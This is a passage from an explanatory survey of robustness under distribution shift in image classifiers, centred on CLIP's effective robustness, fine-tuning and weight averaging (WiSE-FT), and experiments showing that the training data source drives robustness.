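They proved a lower bound on the damage for a linear classifier. Let m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in absolute value. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal features alone. On average, it pushes against the classifier's weights with a strength of at least γ per unit of weight, and σ limits how much it varies around that average. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any image it puts in the positive class, where any score above zero counts as positive. If C is less than τγm, the probability that the shift moves such an image out of the positive class is at least

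1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

The product τγm is the least that the shift can lower the score on average, and C is the largest score that this drop has to cancel. Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and C is 1. Each nuisance feature then lowers the score by 0.025 on average, so 40 features lower it by 1, which only equals C, and the bound guarantees nothing. With 50 features, the bound guarantees that at least 22% of shifts move the image out of the class. With 80 features, it guarantees at least 92%.

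Sanyal and colleagues illustrated the theory with simulated data that had one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. With clean labels, larger training sets improved accuracy both in-distribution and after the shift. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the training labels, larger sets still improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced accuracy after the shift.

The simulation is close to a worst case because it computes the shift for each model from that model's trained weights and points it against them. The correlation was negative when the shift was less than 45 degrees from this direction and became positive as the angle approached 90. As in Miller and colleagues' model, a random shift would almost always be close to 90 degrees from the weights. Label noise therefore makes a classifier vulnerable only to shifts that line up with what it has learned.

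In their experiment with satellite images, they used the benchmark's usual shifted test images, which were taken at later dates and not tailored to the models. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, to recognize five kinds of site. They paired kinds of site with regions of the world, and 90% of the training images matched this pairing, which made region a spurious feature. They also added label noise with a probability of 0.5.

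Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the later images. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the networks did not fit them all. It was close to zero when the labels were noisy but region was not linked to site. In this experiment, the correlation was negative only when a spurious feature, wrong labels and complete memorization were all present.

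Few curated datasets have nearly this much label noise. Web data more plausibly does, and Sanyal and colleagues use their results to question the preference for large, noisy datasets over smaller, cleaner ones. But they did not train models on web-scale data, and the mechanism they describe is strongest when a model completely memorizes its wrong labels. A model that only partly fits hundreds of millions of captions may avoid most of the harm.

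### A falling trend inside a rising one

Even when accuracy over a whole test set follows a rising line, accuracy on some of its images can fall. Suppose a shifted test set has 1,000 images. On 800 of them, an incidental cue from training still works, and on the other 200 it misleads. Three invented models might then score as follows:

| Model | In-distribution | 800 images where the cue works | 200 images where it misleads | All 1,000 shifted images |
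|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| B | 85% | 78% | 50% | 72.4% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 40% | 76.8% |

Model C is the best choice on average but the worst for the 200 images. This does not show in the overall line because the larger group outweighs the smaller one. If the smaller group were patients with a particular condition, choosing the model with the best average would harm them.

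In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets of images on which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. Using a method called OODSelect, they found subsets with correlations as strong as about −0.9, and some of the subsets contained more than half of the test set.

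A search like this can give misleading results. Any two models disagree on some images, so a program that chooses images after seeing the models' answers will find some on which the weaker model happened to be right. A large subset also need not contain many images on which better models do worse, because adding images that every model gets right raises all the scores without changing the models' order.

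A subset on which better models do worse is more convincing when it matches a recognizable group, such as patients with a particular diagnosis, because chance disagreements between models would be unlikely to gather there. On chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

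### Whether popular benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. A test can reveal this reliance only if the shift changes the spurious feature enough to hurt the models that use it. They derive conditions under which a test does this reliably, and show that the correlation should not appear when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks do show the correlation, which many researchers had taken as a sign that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice.

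Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using images of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Suppose one classifier looks only at the ground and is right 95% of the time in training, while another looks only at the animal and is right 85% of the time everywhere. If the ground matches the animal in 90% of the test images, the first classifier still scores higher, despite relying on a shortcut. The second scores higher only when the ground matches the animal in fewer than 85% of the images.

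Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training did as well as algorithms designed to ignore unstable cues. Another possible explanation is that the cues in the benchmarks remained mostly reliable, so ignoring them brought little benefit.

The argument is weaker as a criticism of benchmarks in general. Researchers built ImageNetV2 to test whether progress carried over to new photographs of the same kind, and a test set that kept the usual backgrounds served that purpose. The argument also risks circularity. If researchers accept only tests where in-distribution accuracy fails to predict out-of-distribution accuracy, they cannot use those tests to find out how often spurious features cause serious harm in practice. Measuring that frequency requires images sampled from the places where people will use the models.

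The choice of benchmarks also cannot explain every line. Standard ImageNet models followed a line closely on ObjectNet too, despite its varied backgrounds and camera angles, possibly because they all rely on familiar backgrounds and angles to a similar degree. This shared weakness would lower the whole line without scattering the points around it.

In the main exceptions, models can reach similar in-distribution accuracy by using different features, and the shift damages some of those features much more than others. The fragile feature seems to be stain colour on Camelyon17, was region in the satellite experiment, and may be faint detail under pixel noise. Accuracy on the line is therefore a regularity among models that have learned similar features from similar data, and it looks more general than it is on benchmarks that leave the most fragile features intact.

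In the Stanford article, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. High average accuracy on a shifted test set is weak evidence for that assumption unless the test set includes cases where cues learned in training lead to wrong predictions.

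## CLIP's results on the shifted ImageNet test sets

Taori and colleagues found that, before CLIP, the most accurate models above the line on new photographs were mainly trained on extra data, and the best of these were only a point or two above it. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images instead of labelled ones, scored much further above the line. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) call it the first method with consistent and substantial effective robustness on five natural shifts of ImageNet, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

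### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it on the web. The training task was to find the text that belonged to a given image among 32,768 randomly sampled snippets, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's article announcing the model.

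The two encoders are trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures the match. It equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Let u_i be the vector for the i-th image in a batch and t_j the vector for the j-th text. The model's probability for the correct text is

p_i = exp(cos(u_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u_i, t_j)/τ),

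where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The loss for this image is −ln p_i, which falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. A matching term covers the reverse task of finding the right image for each text, and training reduces the average of the two. This is a contrastive loss, because it pulls true pairs together and pushes all the other pairings apart. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how much small differences in similarity count.

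The probability given to the right caption depends heavily on the number of captions. Suppose that τ is 0.05, the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 to the image, and every other caption has a similarity of 0.2. The right caption gets a probability of 79% if there are three captions and about 0.02% if there are 32,768. A large batch will probably contain several captions about dogs, so a network that can tell only that an image shows a dog cannot do well.

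OpenAI first tried training a network to produce the text for an image, then switched to a contrastive loss, which was four to ten times more efficient at reaching a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer made training another three times more efficient. The best model still took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors.

To classify ImageNet pictures, a user inserts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a lemon". The text encoder converts the 1,000 phrases into vectors, and CLIP picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. These text vectors replace an ordinary classifier's last layer and require no training on labelled images. Averaging the vectors for several phrasings of each class improves accuracy.

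### CLIP against a ResNet-101

OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/14@336px, with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
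| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Two of the seven shifted sets consist of video frames. Across all seven, CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy by up to 75%. For this comparison, ImageNet accuracy is measured only on the classes in each shifted set. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes each, and choosing among 200 is easier than choosing among 1,000, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R doesn't mean that it recognizes paintings and cartoons better than photographs.

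The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is also the least informative, because the dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design and probably makes many of the same mistakes, while CLIP's errors played no part in the selection.

CLIP's advantage is smaller on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% on this test set for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. But CLIP still lost 6.1 points, about half of what the ResNet-101 lost, even though ImageNetV2 is a close copy of ImageNet.

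ObjectNet provides the best evidence against the critics. It varies backgrounds and camera angles, and Yuille and Liu expected networks to fail under such variation, yet CLIP's accuracy was more than double the ResNet-101's. CLIP's large gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are harder to interpret because its web training data contain many drawings and other renditions.

A small part of CLIP's gain on ObjectNet comes from the wording of the class names rather than from vision. CLIP scored 70.0% with ImageNet's class names and 72.3% with ObjectNet's own. On YouTube-BB, one of the video sets, custom names raised accuracy by 26.9 points. ImageNet has no "person" class, so researchers usually combine an ImageNet model's scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, whereas a CLIP user can write "person".

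CLIP did badly on some very simple images. It correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic benchmark, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI's explanation was that CLIP generalized poorly to images its pretraining data did not cover. This is close to what Marcus predicted, except that many more images now resembled the training data. CLIP was also only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging how close the nearest car was.

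### The check for copied test images

With 400 million web images, some test pictures were likely to be in the training data. Instead of removing them and retraining, OpenAI's researchers estimated how much they had helped. For each of 35 datasets, they:

1. ran a program that looks for near-duplicates of the test images in the training data, and set its threshold by inspecting the matches;
2. split the test images into an overlapping part and a clean part;
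3. subtracted zero-shot accuracy on the clean part from accuracy on the whole test set.

If a share q of the test images overlaps with the training data, overall accuracy exceeds accuracy on the clean images by q times the accuracy gap between the overlapping and clean images, and so by at most q. The median overlap was 2.2%, so even a 20-point advantage on overlapping images would raise a typical score by less than half a point.

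Overlap between the training data and the test sets rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird species with 12.1% overlap. A dataset about where photographs were taken had 21.5% overlap but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions of the overlapping images often didn't mention the location. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs were newer than the training data.

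Copied images therefore cannot plausibly explain gains of 35 points or more. But the check is imperfect, because the researchers could not measure how many duplicates their program missed among 400 million images. The overlapping and clean images may also differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, which made accuracy on the overlapping part look 20 points worse. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because OpenAI has not released the training data.

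A search for near-duplicates also misses domain contamination. A million sketches in the training data could help a model classify the images in ImageNet-Sketch even if none of them duplicated a test image. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports an experiment in which CLIP was trained on public LAION data without the images most similar to the test sets. Its accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but remained well above that of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on both.

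### What happens when CLIP trains on ImageNet

OpenAI suspected that ordinary models do well on benchmarks partly by "cheating", like a student who studies only past exam papers. To test this, its researchers kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its vectors for the ImageNet training images.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Only ImageNetV2 improved clearly, by 5.8 points. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

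Effective robustness fell much more than one would guess from these figures. Adapting CLIP raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, so it needed far higher accuracy on the shifted sets to stay the same distance above the line. Its average accuracy there did not improve, which left its effective robustness at about the level of the best earlier ImageNet models.

When the researchers trained the linear classifier on only 16 labelled images per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted sets. Something about learning from ImageNet's examples therefore reduced robustness, even without raising the ImageNet score.

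The classifier may have picked up cues that work only in ImageNet, as OpenAI's exam comparison implies. Or it may have learned ImageNet's labelling conventions, such as which object determines the label when a picture contains several. The gain on ImageNetV2 fits both explanations, because Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's sources as well as its labelling procedure. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had no confident answer.

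CLIP's developers expected zero-shot models to be more robust because they cannot learn patterns specific to ImageNet, but warned that these models can still exploit patterns shared by the web and the test images. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) later compared 89 models on ImageNet images with and without the usual incidental cues, such as water around otters, and found that CLIP models relied on these cues most.

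Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model in two ways, training either only the last layer or the whole network. Training the whole network gave slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, but it lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Training only the last layer lowered it to 72.6%, so most of the larger drop came from changing the image encoder.

They also found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning hurts accuracy on the shifted test sets. When they fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two different learning rates (how far each training step changes the parameters), ImageNet accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points, but accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points.

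Fine-tuning does not remove all of CLIP's advantage over ordinary ImageNet networks. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP models with five network designs and six pretraining datasets. Fine-tuning reduced the models' robustness, but it remained significant for almost all the pretraining datasets. In the figures above, the ResNet-101 kept an average of 43% of its ImageNet accuracy across the five shifted test sets, compared with 80% for fully fine-tuned CLIP and 96% for zero-shot CLIP. OpenAI reached a less favourable conclusion because it compared CLIP with the best earlier models, some of which had also trained on extra data.

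### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). If θ₀ lists the original model's parameters and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, each parameter is the average of its two values. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original.

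| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Last layer, averaged | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
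| Whole network, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

All values are percentages, and both averaged models use α = 0.5. The zero-shot scores differ slightly from OpenAI's because Wortsman and colleagues ran the model themselves, and they used ImageNet's class names for ObjectNet.

Averaging all the weights of zero-shot CLIP and the fully fine-tuned model produced a model that was more accurate than either on every test set in the table, including ImageNet. But it recovered only part of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning. On ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP is 5.7 points above the accuracy predicted by Recht and colleagues' line, the fully fine-tuned model is 1.3 points above it, and the averaged model is about 3.4 points above it. The line was fitted to models with at most 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so the last two figures involve some extrapolation. The averaged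 model is still the better choice for most users because of its higher accuracy.

The improvement is easiest to explain when only the last layer changes. A linear layer computes scores by multiplying its weights by the image's vector, so averaging the two models' weights is exactly the same as averaging their scores. Suppose zero-shot CLIP scores the right answer for a sketch 4 points above "teapot", while the fine-tuned model scores "teapot" 1 point above the right answer. After averaging, the right answer is still ahead by 1.5 points.

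Wortsman and colleagues found that real scores tend to follow this pattern. The fine-tuned model had larger leads on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model did under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot model prevailed more often than not on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

This argument doesn't apply to a whole network, because its scores are not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually produces one that does no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the original model, and accuracy seems to stay high all along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned parameters. Wortsman and colleagues observed this on all six test sets but left the explanation as an open problem.

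Crabbé and colleagues found an internal change that accompanies the loss of robustness. In many zero-shot CLIP models, a few numbers in the image vector were orders of magnitude larger than the average. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was far above 3 in most of the robust zero-shot models, fell after fine-tuning, and was close to 3 in the non-robust models. Kurtosis also closely tracked effective robustness when the weights were interpolated between the original and fine-tuned models. The large numbers cannot be necessary for all robustness, since fine-tuned models kept some without them.

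With α = 0.5, WiSE-FT also raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points on six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photos and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. It lost at most 0.3 points on the original test sets. The method also helped two other caption-trained models, ALIGN and BASIC, and a transformer trained on Google's labelled JFT images.

The best α can depend on how the model was fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that α = 0.5 was no longer close to the best choice with its fine-tuning method, and suggested that the new parameters may have left the region where straight-line averaging works.

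By 2021, the test sets also differed in how much room they left for improvement. With α chosen separately for each set, the averaged model reached 90.3% on ImageNet-R, 81.0% on ImageNet-A, 79.5% on ImageNetV2, 72.1% on ObjectNet and 65.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These figures are slightly optimistic because α was chosen using the test results. ImageNet-R was the closest to saturation, since no later model could gain more than ten points on it. The averaged model correctly classified four fifths of the supposedly difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, so that set had lost much of its original purpose.

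### Whether ImageNet is a fair baseline

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as its baseline. ImageNet is in-distribution for a ResNet-101 trained on it, but somewhat out-of-distribution for zero-shot CLIP.

Comparing CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks can make CLIP look more robust than it is. An ImageNet-trained network has an advantage on ImageNet that disappears on every other test set. CLIP has no such advantage, so its scores will be closer together across test sets even if it handles unfamiliar images no better. Miller and colleagues had seen a similar effect with ImageNet networks tested on CIFAR-10.

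One solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference test sets, one resembling each model's training data. In the two invented cases below, both models score 76% on ImageNet but differ on a set of captioned web photographs:

| Invented model | ImageNet | Web photographs | Shifted set | Predicted from ImageNet alone | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 76% | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
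| Trained on web images | 76% | 60% | 64% | 54% | 64% |

The formula logit(shifted) = 0.5 · logit(ImageNet) + 0.5 · logit(web) − 0.2 predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on both other sets. The web-trained model has ten points of effective robustness by the usual measure but none when the prediction uses both sets, because its higher accuracy on web photographs accounts for its higher accuracy on the shifted set.

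*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* takes this approach with ImageNet and YFCC. According to Crabbé and colleagues, none of the models examined this way, including CLIP models, was significantly more robust than the others on the five natural shifts of ImageNet.

CLIP recognizes 60% of the sketches and the ResNet-101 only 25%, whichever baseline is used, and those accuracies are what matter to someone who needs to classify sketches. But the result with the new baseline undermines the claim that CLIP has a general ability to withstand distribution shift beyond being accurate on a wider range of images.

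Effective robustness also depends partly on the choice of reference sets. If a reference set contained many sketches, accuracy on it would predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch very well, and almost no model could show effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. Crabbé and colleagues kept ImageNet as their only reference because they wanted to explain the clear differences that appear there.

Comparing CLIP with either baseline cannot establish why CLIP is more accurate. CLIP and the ResNet-101 differ in the amount and variety of their training data, their use of captions and their architecture, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their comparison could not separate these factors.

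## Training experiments on what makes CLIP robust

Researchers can separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness by training new models from scratch and changing one ingredient at a time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five candidates:

- the number of training images;
- the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the training set contains and in what proportions;
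- the use of captions during training;
- the use of written class names and phrases at test time;
- the contrastive loss.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) concludes that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. The experiments left out architecture and model size because OpenAI's researchers had already found that neither affected it.

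### More images and different images

Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work for the effect of the number of images instead of running new experiments. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on random fractions of a dataset stay on the same line.

These results suggest that adding more images of the same kind moves a model along the line, and that only a different kind of image moves it off. Applying this to CLIP is an extrapolation, because the ImageNet experiments made the dataset smaller, and nobody has collected 400 million images by ImageNet's procedure to see whether a model trained on them would stay on the line.

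### The same images with captions and with labels

Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with both captions and class labels, to test captions separately from images. ImageNet's 2011 release lists a web address for each picture, and for those from Flickr they retrieved the title, description and tags that the photographer had written. After removing pictures outside the ImageNet contest's training set and texts with profanity, they had 463,622 captioned images, a little over a third of that training set.

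These captions resemble ordinary web text. For example, a picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". In 94% of cases, the class name appears in the title, description or tags.

They then trained a ResNet-50 image encoder in two ways on the same pictures. One version learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and the other learned to predict class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both versions fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Training with captions therefore gave no visible gain in effective robustness when the images were the same.

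Training on full captions also made the model less accurate, with a score of 31.5% on ImageNet compared with 48.7% for the version trained on labels. When the researchers replaced each caption with a stock phrase containing the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5%, but robustness did not improve.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness again did not. These runs had low accuracy, however. The caption-trained model recognized only 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch images, and a modest difference in robustness would be hard to see at that level.

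### The same captions with less language

A second set of runs used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line, so Fang and colleagues asked whether the images alone, without the text, could produce the same result.

The researchers started from a vision transformer trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and instead trains the network to match two altered copies of each picture. They then searched the YFCC captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the images whose text matched exactly one class. This left 1.7 million images, 11% of the collection, which they used as ordinary labelled data for fine-tuning. The labels were rough, and the class sizes were very uneven, from one image in the rarest class to 280,351 in the most common.

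| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The second model's labels still came from captions, but it never used a text encoder. Fang and colleagues argue that captions matter mainly because they let developers use varied images without paying anyone to label them.

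YFCC and ImageNet-Captions both come from Flickr, so the difference between them can't be due to the website. They differ much more in how their images were selected. ImageNet's makers searched for one noun at a time and had workers confirm that each image showed it, whereas YFCC contains whatever people uploaded with an English title or description.

The contrast between the two datasets depends on using ImageNet accuracy as the baseline. As noted earlier, the ranking of ImageNet-trained and YFCC-trained models can reverse when the baseline is YFCC accuracy. The finding about captions is more reliable because it comes from comparing models trained on the same images.

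### Class names and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues also varied the phrases a trained CLIP model uses to classify images. In more than a hundred runs, they changed the number of phrases, used synonyms for the classes, dropped the phrases, or surrounded the class name with random words. Some of these changes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into the model's answers had the same effect.

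Finally, they tested several image-only methods related to CLIP's contrastive loss, all pretrained on ImageNet. These models showed little or no effective robustness, so training with such a loss on ImageNet does not produce it. The loss may still help a network make better use of more varied images, which this experiment did not test.

### Six sources of captioned images

Fang and colleagues had compared only two training distributions. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each. They varied the number of images and the length of training to obtain a separate line for each source.

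| Source | Origin | Image and caption pairs | Test sets where it did especially well |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | – |
| LAION | Web pages from 2014–2021 | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 forums on Reddit | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | A stock image seller | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
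| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | – |

On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line. On the other test sets the lines separated, and no source was best on every test set. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, which probably helps with sketches. RedCaps consists mostly of user-posted photographs of things other than people, and these may resemble ObjectNet's photographs of household objects.

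Training on a dataset therefore helps with particular shifts, apparently those that bring the test images closer to the dataset's contents, rather than giving every model a single level of robustness.

Combining data sources averaged their strengths rather than adding them together. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the line fell between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture. When they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 behaved the same way.

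The line for a mixture of data sources was also predictable. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, the resulting accuracies fell on the same line as those of a single model trained on both. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source will affect robustness without retraining on all the data.

A mixture can still be the sensible choice for someone who expects several kinds of shift, because it avoids the worst line on each, though it doesn't match the best.

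### Why mixing averages robustness

Nguyen and colleagues explain the averaging with a simple model of two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is a list of numbers

x = yθ + noise,

where θ is the direction that separates the classes. Every source of images has its own θ, and so does every test set. Let ρ_ID and ρ_shift measure how strong the separation is compared with the noise in the original and shifted test sets. For linear classifiers trained on a source with direction θ, the probit accuracies on the two test sets fall close to a line through the origin with slope

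[cos(θ_shift, θ) · ρ_shift] / [cos(θ_ID, θ) · ρ_ID].

The number of training images multiplies both probit accuracies by the same factor, so it doesn't change the slope of the line relating them. The slope depends on the direction of the training source compared with the directions of the two test sets. A source closer to the shifted test set gives a steeper line.

If someone combines n₁ images from a source with direction θ₁ and n₂ from a source with direction θ₂, the new direction is the weighted average

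(n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

Substituting this into the slope gives a fraction whose numerator and denominator are each a weighted sum of the corresponding terms for the two sources. If the denominators are positive, this fraction lies between the fractions for the two sources, just as a student's overall mark on two exams lies between the marks for each.

Suppose that the shifted test set's direction is 60 degrees from that of the original one, and that both are equally noisy. The effect on a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy is then:

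| Invented training source | Slope | Accuracy on the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| A, in the direction of the original test set | 0.50 | 74% |
| B, turned 20 degrees towards the shifted one | 0.82 | 85% |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.65 | 80% |

A linear classifier has only one direction, so it must compromise, whereas a deep network could in principle treat sketches and photographs differently and do well on both. The measured mixtures behaved like the linear model, which suggests that networks of this size, trained on up to 30 million pairs, largely did not do this.

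### How far small runs can be extended

Most of these runs used 15 million image-text pairs or fewer, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP and several billion for later models. Nguyen and colleagues had little choice but to use smaller datasets, because they needed dozens of models and they report that one of OpenAI's training runs used 592 GPUs for 18 days.

They give two main reasons for expecting the results to hold at larger sizes. Developers of an open version of CLIP observed that their models trained on 15 million samples or fewer lay on the same line as OpenAI's. Miller and colleagues had also found that networks trained on 1% of a dataset lay on the same line as those trained on all of it. Both reasons support extending the line for a single source, but they give weaker support to the claim about mixing, because a much larger network might keep the strengths of several sources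 separate.

"Diversity" is also a loose description of what these experiments changed. Fang and colleagues credit a "more diverse training distribution", but they changed the source of the images, and sources differ in many ways at once. If diversity meant the number of sources, Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures should have beaten the best single source, but they did not.

### Adding one style at a time

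Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied diversity directly, by controlling how many visual styles the training set contained. They started with ImageNet-Captions and other photographs. They then added pictures from DomainNet, a collection that sorts images of the same classes into photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. The model, the training procedure and the approximate number of images stayed the same. In each test, the model had to recognize a fixed group of classes in one style. These are the results for sketches:

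| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though none of the added pictures were sketches. Because the researchers controlled what they added, this is good evidence that the model generalized to an unfamiliar style. But the gain closed only about 43% of the accuracy gap with a model that had trained on sketches of the test classes.

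Variety helped less in other cases. The models did badly on doodles even when the training set contained every other style, plus doodles of other classes. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one by one, some raised accuracy considerably and others slightly lowered it, so the effect also depends on how the added style relates to the test style.

More surprisingly, training on sketches of other classes did not help the model recognize sketches of the test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, that every sketch shows one of the classes sketched in its training data. When they instead used training sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with few styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with many. Training on only some classes in a style can therefore mislead a model, which is similar to the problem of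 missing combinations that Yuille and Liu described.

Classifiers trained on labels also became more robust as the number of styles grew, but the caption-trained models were consistently more robust on the same mixtures. Language or the contrastive loss may therefore also have some effect.

### The case that captions matter

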